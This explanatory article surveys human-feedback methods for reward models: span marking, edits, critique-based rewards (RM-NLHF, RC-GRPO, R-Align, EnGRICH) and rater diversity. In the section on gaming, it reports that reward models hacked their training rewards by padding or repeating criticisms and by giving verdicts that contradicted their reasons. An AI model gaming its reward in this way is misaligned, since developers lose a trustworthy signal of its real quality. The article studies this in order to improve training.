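Another possible explanation for the first result is that the AI models that scored the separate qualities may have given different scores than people would have. The study is therefore better evidence about the danger of a badly chosen list of qualities than about the value of human ratings.

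It does show how much longer such ratings would take. Raters took an average of 53 seconds to compare two images overall, and a total of 186 seconds to compare them on the eight aspects of image quality. They spent much of that time on comparisons they couldn't decide. They were unsure which image was more disturbing in 83% of cases, and which was funnier in almost 99%.

### Marked passages

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part of it is wrong. If a ten-sentence answer contains one false sentence and gets a low score, training makes all ten sentences less likely. If the rater marks the false sentence, the developer can apply the penalty to that sentence.

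Wu and colleagues' 2023 work is an early example of detailed feedback for language models. In this line of research, as Collins and colleagues describe it, people judged particular features of a text, such as factual accuracy or coherence, instead of giving one verdict on the whole. The results were one reason Collins and colleagues expected detailed feedback to help with images too.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in each of two answers and ticked reasons for every highlight. Highlights could overlap, so a rater could approve of a paragraph but object to a phrase in it. Raters then gave reasons for liking or disliking each answer as a whole. This step is important because a missing warning or an unanswered question has no passage to highlight.

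Highlighting passages by hand is slow and expensive, so AI is an appealing substitute. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared language models with people on three tasks that involved marking and classifying passages. Agreement between the models and the human annotators was moderate overall, but could reach the level found among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The study did not train a reward model, so it is unclear whether AI highlights would work as well as human ones for training one.

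### Edits

An edit shows what a better answer would look like. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Nvidia recruited more than 7,000 people from over 80 regions. Some wrote feedback on how helpful an answer was. The team combined the feedback on each answer, and a separate group used it to revise the answer.

Nvidia used this data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits. When a user asks a question, the two models can work on several drafts, and the answers improve with more drafts, feedback and edits.

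An original answer and its edited version can also serve as a preference pair. The two share most of their text, so the label is a strong hint about which words made the difference. But if the editor corrected a date and also cut a paragraph, the pair doesn't show which change mattered more. To learn that, the developer needs the feedback that prompted the edit.

### Written critiques and lucky verdicts

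In a written critique, raters can name a quality that the rating form doesn't list, point to the relevant passage and explain how much it matters. Having to justify a choice may also make raters weigh the two answers more carefully, according to research cited in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Generative reward models also write critiques, but developers usually train them only on their verdicts, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 if not. The same method works well for mathematics, because a model rarely reaches the right number by bad reasoning, but a guess between two answers has a 50% chance of matching the human choice.

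Suppose a reward model can judge 60% of the pairs correctly and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right on 80% of all pairs, but a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training rewards those guesses, and any critiques attached to them, as much as the other correct verdicts.

In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the task was to write ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. An expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The expert also noted that the second answer left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the second answer too, but because it had emojis and a heading that labelled the ads as under 100 characters. It gave none of the expert's four reasons. The larger o3 checked the length and gave three.

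*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how common this is by comparing AI critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3. The paper puts the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques at 20 to 30% for leading models. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%) and for a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters (44%).

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a flawed critique. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used HelpSteer3 but found a rate of only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge several raters' comments into one reference critique and then judge whether other critiques captured its main reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, which is not surprising, since it wrote the references. The specialized reward model RRM-32B had a rate of 59%.

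Both methods can also penalize a critique that gives a good reason the reference doesn't mention. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it rarely matters because strong models mostly give the same reasons. That argument is weaker than it looks, because strong models may judge responses in similar ways to the model that wrote the references.

Still, bad reasons seem to matter even when the verdict is right. Lai and colleagues trained policies with several reward models and checked what predicted the policies' average performance. On HelpSteer3, performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of a reward model's verdicts that were both right and well reasoned, but only 0.37 with the reward model's accuracy. However, there were only a few reward models, and the team had trained some of them to give better reasons. Their accuracies also all fell between about 73% and 76%, and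 such a narrow range makes a correlation with accuracy harder to see.

### RM-NLHF: a bonus for the right reasons

RM-NLHF, the method that Alibaba researchers introduce in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, pays a generative reward model extra for giving the same reasons as a human rater. Training on a pair with a human critique works as follows:

1. The reward model judges the pair eight times. Each judgment has a critique and a verdict.
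2. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, picks out the core arguments in the human critique and in each AI critique, and counts how many match.
3. The match count gives a precision (the share of the AI's arguments that match a human one) and a recall (the share of the human's arguments that the AI found). F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
4. Each judgment gets a reward, and training makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely.

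The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rater made two core arguments, and the AI critique makes three, including both of the rater's. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the critique earns the bonus. If the critique instead makes six arguments and only one matches the rater's, precision is 1/6, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.25, so it earns no bonus.

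The bonus is most useful when all eight verdicts are right. If only the verdicts are rewarded, all eight judgments earn 1, none is above average and the reward model learns nothing. The bonus gives judgments with good reasons a higher reward than those with bad ones.

A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. Wang and colleagues had found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. When they also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, the reward model's accuracy fell.

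They tested a version with 7 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, where it had to pick the better answer. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.648 with the bonus and 0.616 without it, a gain of 3.2 percentage points, but the seven scores it lists with the bonus average 0.634. Either the reported 0.648 or one of those scores must be wrong. If the error is in the average, the gain is only 1.9 points. Accuracy did rise on all seven benchmarks.

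The researchers then used both reward models to train a small chatbot, and four AI judges compared the results. The chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons on average, and the one trained with the verdict-only reward model won 39%. The lead varied by judge and was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro but less than 6 with Kimi K2.5. The winning chatbot also wrote shorter answers, so its lead didn't come from greater length.

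### Extending scarce critiques to unlabeled data

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs used to train RM-NLHF, only 36,255 had them, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a judgment would have earned if a human critique had been available.

MetaRM predicts a reward from the prompt, both answers and the AI critique. It is trained to minimize squared error on the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the true reward is known. On other pairs, the reward for a correct verdict is MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is larger.

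As training changes the way the reward model writes, a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update it at every step with new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs. In a smaller experiment, they hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. Using the updated MetaRM worked about as well on the benchmarks as having human critiques for the whole dataset, and better than using a fixed MetaRM. Giving the bonus only on the half with critiques was worse than giving no bonus. The researchers attribute this to conflicting rewards, since the same judgment could receive different rewards depending on which half the pair came from.

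### Stricter rules: RC-GRPO and R-Align

Under RM-NLHF, a right verdict with worthless reasons still earns 1. Two other methods from 2026 pay nothing for it.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Alibaba's Qwen team multiplies the score for a reward model's verdict by a score for its reasons. Later work calls this method RC-GRPO. To score the reasons, one AI breaks each human critique into separate points, and another matches those points with the reward model's reasons. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague reason that touches on everything doesn't count several times.

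The score for the reasons is their average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human points come earlier. For each matching reason, one calculates the share of reasons up to and including it that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the reward model gives three reasons. If the first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first and second match, it is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

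The paper also shows that training on verdicts alone makes the reward model's reasons worse. Before training, the reasons covered 25% of the human points on HelpSteer3. Verdict-only training reduced this to 21%, while RC-GRPO raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training, but fell almost to zero with RC-GRPO. Verdict accuracy during training was about the same with both methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

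RC-GRPO raised the larger model's average accuracy on two benchmarks of harder judgments from 80.3% to 84.6%, and the smaller model's from 76.8% to 82.9%. A chatbot trained with the larger reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, while one trained with its verdict-only counterpart scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts, the gain was about two points, and the margins of error overlapped.

R-Align is simpler. An AI judge compares the reward model's critique with a reference critique and decides whether the model's critique gives the main reasons for the preference. The reward is 1 if the judge approves and the reward model's verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise. For a 14-billion-parameter model, R-Align reduced the share of correct verdicts that had bad reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 29%, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 47%. Policies trained with R-Align reward models scored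 about two points higher on average across eight benchmarks than policies trained with verdict-only reward models.

R-Align relies much less on human critiques. For most of its training data, it gave Gemini 3 Pro the preferred answer and asked it to explain why that answer was better. This is an easy way to get a critique for any preference label, but the explanation may not be the rater's actual reason. If a rater chose an answer by mistake, Gemini will still give a plausible argument for it.

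### EnGRICH: from critiques to rubrics

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *EnGRICH* that these methods reduce a critique to a number. A reward of 1 doesn't show which argument the reward model missed. EnGRICH instead turns critiques into rubrics, which are short lists of the points a good critique of a particular pair should make.

It uses two helper models during training. The first writes the rubric. It learns from rubrics that a stronger AI has extracted from human critiques, and then writes one to five points for any new pair, without seeing a human critique or the correct verdict. The second helper checks the reward model's critique against each point and marks the point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

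q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the critique had left out the incorrect point instead of getting it wrong, q would be 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. The formula is a version of F1 in which a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. A critique with the wrong verdict still gets 0, and one with the right verdict gets 1 + λq. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the critique in the example gets 1.33.

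The rubric also helps when the reward model gets a pair wrong in all eight attempts. All the rewards are then 0, so the model normally learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH picks one of the failed critiques and shows the model which points that critique missed or got wrong, but not the correct verdict. If the revised judgment is right, it replaces the failed one. Its reward of 1.33 is 1.17 above the group's average and the other seven rewards are 0.17 below, so the model can learn from the pair.

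The model that writes rubrics also continues to be trained. It receives a higher reward when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with incorrect ones. For pairs with a human critique, its rubrics should also rank the AI critiques in the same order as a rubric based on that human critique.

All four methods give 0 for a wrong verdict, but they treat a right one differently:

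| Method | Reward for a right verdict | If no reason matches | Source of the reference reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 1, or 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5 | 1 | Human critiques; MetaRM predicts the bonus elsewhere |
| RC-GRPO | Average precision of the reasons | 0 | Human critiques |
| R-Align | 1 if an AI judge accepts the critique, otherwise 0 | 0 | Critiques that Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled |
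| EnGRICH | 1 + λq | 1 | Rubrics from a model that learned from human critiques |

### What the rubrics added

Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference label. They compared EnGRICH with their own re-runs of the earlier methods on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
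|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH gained about three points over training on verdicts alone. The re-run of RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other, so it reproduced almost none of the improvement originally reported. This doesn't settle whether the original result holds, because the re-run was done by a team with a rival method, used different base models and about a third as much data, and trained only a small set of added parameters. RC-GRPO was at a further disadvantage because it can use only pairs with critiques, which left it with 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs.

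In Li and colleagues' tests of EnGRICH, human critiques improved accuracy only when a model applied their criteria to other pairs and kept adapting them. When the researchers applied the rubrics only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4, the same as for training on verdicts alone. When they stopped updating the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7. The human contribution still seems to matter, because accuracy and the quality of the AI critiques rose with each increase from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques.

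Policies benefited too, though by less than one might expect from the 52% to 39% result for RM-NLHF. On a test of following precise instructions, a small chatbot scored 87.1% after training with EnGRICH and 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model. On creative writing, the scores were 21.4 and 19.2. The policy trained with the re-run of RM-NLHF scored within about half a point of the verdict-only one on all three tests.

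### How reward models gamed the new signals

All these methods train the generative reward model to earn a reward of its own, so it can game that reward before any policy can exploit the reward model.

Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the rater's arguments that the AI critique mentioned. The reward model learned to produce many criticisms, because a critique with twenty arguments that include both of a rater's two has a recall of 1. The training reward rose, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell. F1 prevents this because it also takes precision into account. Only two of the twenty arguments match the rater's, so the critique's precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

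Late in long training runs, the reward model began to game F1 by repeating the same criticism. Its critiques became extremely long, the bonus rose without any real improvement, and its verdicts got worse. A strict count of matches would not have rewarded repetition, so the AI judge was probably counting the copies as extra matches. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that it checks for repetition first.

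Rewarding the reasons alone also fails. When the RC-GRPO team left the verdict out of the reward, the model wrote reasons that matched the human ones and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. This is why all four methods give no reward for a wrong verdict.

The newer formulas may also have weaknesses. EnGRICH's score depends only on how a critique handles the points on the rubric. A critique that covers them all and adds fifteen irrelevant complaints still gets a perfect score, so in this respect the score is closer to recall than to ordinary F1. RC-GRPO's average precision has a similar weakness, because irrelevant reasons at the end of the list don't lower it. Neither paper reports excessive numbers of criticisms, and EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods. But EnGRICH went through its data only once, and RM-NLHF's repetition problem appeared only in longer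 training.

### Costs and the reliance on AI judges

Good critiques are expensive, and the teams disagree about how much that matters. Wang and colleagues built MetaRM because they considered human critiques too costly and difficult to collect at scale. The RC-GRPO paper says its format adds no work beyond having raters organize their reasons into separate points, which is true only for projects that already ask for reasons.

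People can also find it harder to agree on reasons than on a choice. For RC-GRPO's creative-writing test set, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and removing those on which they disagreed left 207. If a training set loses examples at the same rate, each usable critique takes far more than one person's time.

RM-NLHF increased the time for a training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter model when critiques were compared in parallel. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini as the judge partly because it cost $2 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

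The AI judge is a bigger concern than the price, because a human critique affects training only through the AI's judgment of whether two texts make the same argument. To check the judge, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 AI critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini classified 42 of them correctly when it compared their core arguments with the human critique, but only 24, no better than chance, when it had no human critique to compare them with. Human critiques therefore make the judge's task much easier. But with only 49 examples, the 42 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

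In RC-GRPO, two different AI judges gave almost identical scores when measuring how well various models' reasons matched human ones. This suggests that the choice of judge has little effect on the ranking of models. But both judges could still make the same mistakes, and a reward model will tend to learn to exploit such mistakes during training, as it did with repetition.

All four methods also take their human critiques from one dataset, HelpSteer3, whose raters wrote in English even when the answers were in other languages. Wang and colleagues warn that these critiques may not transfer well to people in other regions or cultures, who may want different things from an answer. A reward model can learn to reproduce a rater's reasons accurately and still misjudge answers for users who would have given different reasons.

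## Raters from varied backgrounds

Users can disagree with both a rater's choice and the reasons for it, so many researchers want raters who resemble the users in age, politics, country and other respects. They argue that groups of people judge the same answers differently, and that a reward model trained on one group's labels applies that group's judgments to everyone. Their argument needs both claims, because the choice of raters wouldn't affect the policy if groups judged alike or if training averaged out their differences.

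Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both claims with the same data in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

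All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from an old chatbot without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters are likely to disagree more about these answers than about answers on a topic like spreadsheets.

### How differently groups judge

The paper reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but its regression measures odds, and the differences look smaller as shares of people. The last column below converts each result to shares, for an answer that splits the comparison group evenly.

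| Group (compared with) | Quality | Change in odds | Share of the group that agrees if half the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men (women) | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Black raters (White raters) | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
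| Black raters (White raters) | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 (ages 18–30) | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

These are the only significant results among 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four. Most are too strong to be due to chance, but the two for conservatives are the least certain. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any quality.

Raters within the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and it was 0.38 for both women and men. Knowing a rater's group therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

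*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covered far more countries and topics. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts to 21 chatbots and rated up to four answers at a time on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers hid the slider's number so that participants wouldn't anchor on earlier scores, but they acknowledge that people use such a scale somewhat inconsistently.

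The rankings of the chatbots, all from 2023, depended on who was rating them. One chatbot fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Some of it also reflects what people talked about, since certain chatbots did well on controversial subjects and badly on neutral ones. But differences remained when people asked practically the same question, such as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

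### Whose judgments reach the policy

To test the second claim, Ali and colleagues trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Each group supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the models' new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each one as emotionally aware or not.

Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White raters' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters'. These directions make sense because when raters already find an answer inoffensive or emotionally aware, their ratings do less to change the model.

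The groups' judgments do affect the policy, but only slightly, and this result depends on GPT-4o-mini's scoring. Two experts agreed with about 85% of its scores on 50 answers, but the study didn't ask Black or conservative users which model they preferred. They might well have chosen the one trained on their own group's ratings.

The team used DPO for these experiments, so there was no reward model between the raters and the policy. In a separate test, training for both qualities lowered toxicity by 0.159 with DPO but by only 0.020 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The size of the group effects might therefore be quite different in the usual procedure with a reward model.

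Kirk and colleagues calculated how well the chatbot that a panel of participants rated highest suited people left out of the panel. They did not train any models. Panels of 10 picked a poor chatbot more often than panels of 100. In the American sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than mixed panels of the same size.

Panels of 100 white people served the population as a whole slightly better than mixed panels did, but served people who weren't white worse. The average over all users can therefore improve while a minority ends up worse off. Mixed panels can't satisfy everyone either, since even the most popular chatbot was the favorite only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others.

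### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings before training. The table shows how much each version lowered the toxicity score compared with the untrained models.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five levels | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three levels | −0.225 |
| Every rating, merged into two levels | −0.198 |
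| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's label for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-level rating scale lowered it 22% more than a two-level scale. The absolute differences were 0.084 and 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1.

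The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the result, because a vote turns 5,475 toxicity ratings into 1,761 labels. It can't explain all of it, since averaging also leaves one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. But the lack of data probably does explain why the unanimous version failed, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, or some 260.

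Majority voting may have done poorly simply because three raters choosing among five levels often produce no majority. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, the vote picks one of them at random, while the average is 3. This would explain why voting did barely better than using one rater's label. Averaging also hides the disagreement from the model, so its success is evidence against the idea that the disagreement itself helped.

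The comparison of scales also has a problem. The researchers made the binary version from the five-point ratings, without asking anyone to choose between two options, and dropped everyone who had answered "neutral". The three-level version kept those people and recovered 0.027 of the 0.044 difference, so much of the apparent advantage of a finer scale may come from keeping the neutral ratings.

These experiments also used the same raters throughout, so they don't test whether a more varied group of raters makes a model less toxic. They are still a good reason to store individual ratings and to avoid votes among three people.

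### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of users want a short answer to some question and 40% want a long one, and the reward model learns this split exactly, so it scores the short answer 0.41 higher. If the KL weight β is again 0.1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the short answer about 98% of the time.

With β = 1, the policy would match the split, but fewer users would get the length they prefer. Without information about who is asking, the policy would give a user the preferred length with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A policy that always writes short answers satisfies 60% of users. Doing better requires either information about which length the user prefers or an answer that suits both groups.

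When there are more than two answers, the scores also depend on which answers people compared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that a reward model trained on labels from mixed groups, without information about who gave which label, in effect ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO.

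Suppose 60 users rank three answers A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A. Most users prefer A to B. But averaged over each answer's comparisons with the other two, 60% of users prefer A and 70% prefer B, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore scores B highest. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored highest. The developer never decided to favor compromises, though B may be a reasonable one because nobody ranks it last.

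### Confident scores for contested answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models usually don't learn how divided people are, though all of the above assumes that they do. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four raters each), which the published versions had merged into one label per pair.

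Raters preferred opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, after researchers set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. In the samples the researchers read to find out why, length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of the MultiPref ones, and formatting in 32% and 20%. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 24% and 14%. Few of the disagreements looked like carelessness, though the classification is a judgment and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well.

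The team then trained reward models on the merged labels. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner, 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The average gap for contested pairs was therefore closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

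For reward models that give a single score, the size of the gap between two responses' scores did not help identify contested pairs. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these models got between 0.40 and 0.49.

AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the judge favored the compliant answer in 68% of cases. It would therefore tend to give lower scores to a chatbot whose developer had chosen a cautious policy.

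### Soft labels and predicted distributions

The simplest remedy is the soft label, which is the share of raters who chose an answer. Like an ordinal label, it lies between 0 and 1. Training on it is equivalent to training on each rater's label separately.

*Diverging Preferences* tested the separate labels. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the reward model's average confidence in its own choice fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and on agreed ties it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The model became less confident overall, but no better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Soft labels also can't prevent the 98% result above, because that result already assumes a reward model that has learned the 60–40 split perfectly.

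Few datasets have enough raters per pair to calculate such shares. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used an AI model to estimate them. They had Llama-3-70B judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A vote of 10 to 0 gives a margin of 1, 8 to 2 gives 0.6, and 5 to 5 gives 0. With the margin loss, more one-sided votes push the scores further apart.

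This raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated human preferences from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, but made no difference on prompts with one right answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and the human preferences were three people's guesses about how ten others would vote. Ten samples from one AI model may also vary in different ways than ten people do.

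A more ambitious remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version from *Diverging Preferences*, the model predicts an average and a standard deviation. The standard deviation represents how much raters differ, which a single score can't show. Suppose answer A's average is 1 point above answer B's and the scores vary independently. If both standard deviations are 1, 14% of raters would still score B at least half a point above A. If both are 0.35, about 0.1% would.

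Another version predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. If half the raters score an answer 1 and half score it 5, its average is 3, the same as an answer that everyone scores 3. Multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s distinguishes the two answers, giving 0.25 for the divisive one and 0 for the other.

These methods detected contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, and the version with averages and standard deviations picked the preferred answer as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues' older method reached only 0.55 to 0.57 and picked the preferred answer much less accurately. Even at an AUROC of 0.65, the method wrongly ranks a pair people agree on as more contested than a contested pair about a third of the time. It could help a developer choose pairs to inspect, but discarding or down-weighting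 pairs based only on its results would also affect many that people agree on.

### Predicting a group or a person

Developers could train a separate reward model for each demographic group, so that one score doesn't have to serve everybody. The main objection is that demographics predict an individual's judgment poorly, as the low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, provide stronger evidence for this objection. They asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different groups alike. Answers varied with age, politics and education. But a model trained on one group of raters usually predicted that group's answers no better than models trained on other groups did. Some groups were easier to predict regardless of whose answers the model was trained on.

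However, Lerner and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about annotators greatly improved predictions of their individual judgments of hate speech. They also found that an equally weighted average of separate group models predicted the judgments of people who belong to several of the groups better than one model trained on everyone. Group models can thus give small groups more weight, even if none of them describes its own group especially well.

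It also matters which characteristics raters differ on. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the stated values of 50,116 survey respondents, nearly all in Europe, with those of ten chatbots. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely respondents matched the chatbots as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. The two together explained substantially more. The respondents answered survey questions rather than rating AI output, but the results suggest that quotas for age and gender within one country would miss much of this variation.

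Leaving a group out of the rater pool can matter even when its members disagree with each other. Suppose 52% of women and 47% of men prefer answer A to answer B. Knowing a person's gender then barely helps predict their choice. But if the reward model learns these shares exactly and β is 0.1, a policy trained on women's labels writes A 69% of the time, and one trained on men's labels writes it 23% of the time. Real reward models aren't accurate enough to reproduce a 5-point difference on every pair, but they can learn a small preference that recurs across thousands of pairs.

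Developers can also model each rater individually instead of by group. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represented each annotator with a list of numbers, which the model learned from that person's labels and used to adjust its predictions. This improved predictions on six of eight datasets, by 4 to 17% on four that had more than 50 annotators. The tasks were older ones, such as detecting hate speech and comparing jokes. The method also needs labels from the person whose judgment it predicts, which a new chatbot user hasn't provided.

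### When nobody knows who the raters are

Many datasets don't record who gave each label, which makes the labels hard to interpret even when there are many of them. A 60–40 split in favor of a short answer over a long one could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer the short one and 40% firmly prefer the long one, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the short one 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, without information about the raters, no method that fits a model in the usual way, by minimizing its average loss over the dataset, can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary.

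*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which extra questions would help explain why raters disagree. One option is to ask the same person the same question twice. The two answers will always match if everyone has a firm preference, but only 52% of the time if everyone chooses the short answer with probability 0.6 each time. Offering a "no preference" option can also help, because it keeps indifferent people from adding random choices to the data. The paper cautions that a stable disagreement isn't necessarily a difference in values that deserves respect, since people can be consistently mistaken.

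A third approach is to have people compare three answers at once. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argued in 2025 that choices between two answers can't reveal the hidden types of rater in a dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a proof that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers. This work calls such data "ternary preferences", but other papers, such as *TODO* (2024), use the term for a choice between two answers with the option of a tie.

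A small example shows why the third answer helps. Take a short, a medium and a long answer, and imagine two populations:

- In one, half the people always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one.
- In the other, all six possible rankings are equally common.

Both populations split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so we can't distinguish them from pairwise choices without knowing which choices came from the same person. We can distinguish them by asking people to pick the best of all three answers, because a third of the mixed population picks the medium answer and nobody in the divided population does.

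Once the data are good enough to tell types of rater apart, the developer can look for those types with expectation-maximization. This method estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, trains a policy for every type, uses those policies to improve the estimates, and repeats. The developer still has to decide how many types to look for and which policy a new user should get.

Recording an anonymous code for each rater is an easier precaution. If the same person prefers a short response to a medium one in one task and a medium response to a long one in another, researchers can use the code to combine the two labels into part of that person's ranking. PRISM includes such codes, with a median of 19 comparisons per person.

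### Answers that differ enough to choose between

Raters from varied backgrounds can't show how their preferences differ if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing, people chose among four answers. Three of these reflected different values, for instance a religious, a secular and a balanced reply to someone who is grieving.

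People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security. By the paper's measure, these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. That figure leaves out cases where participants chose the fourth answer, an ordinary reply from a Llama model, so it may understate how satisfied people were with standard answers.

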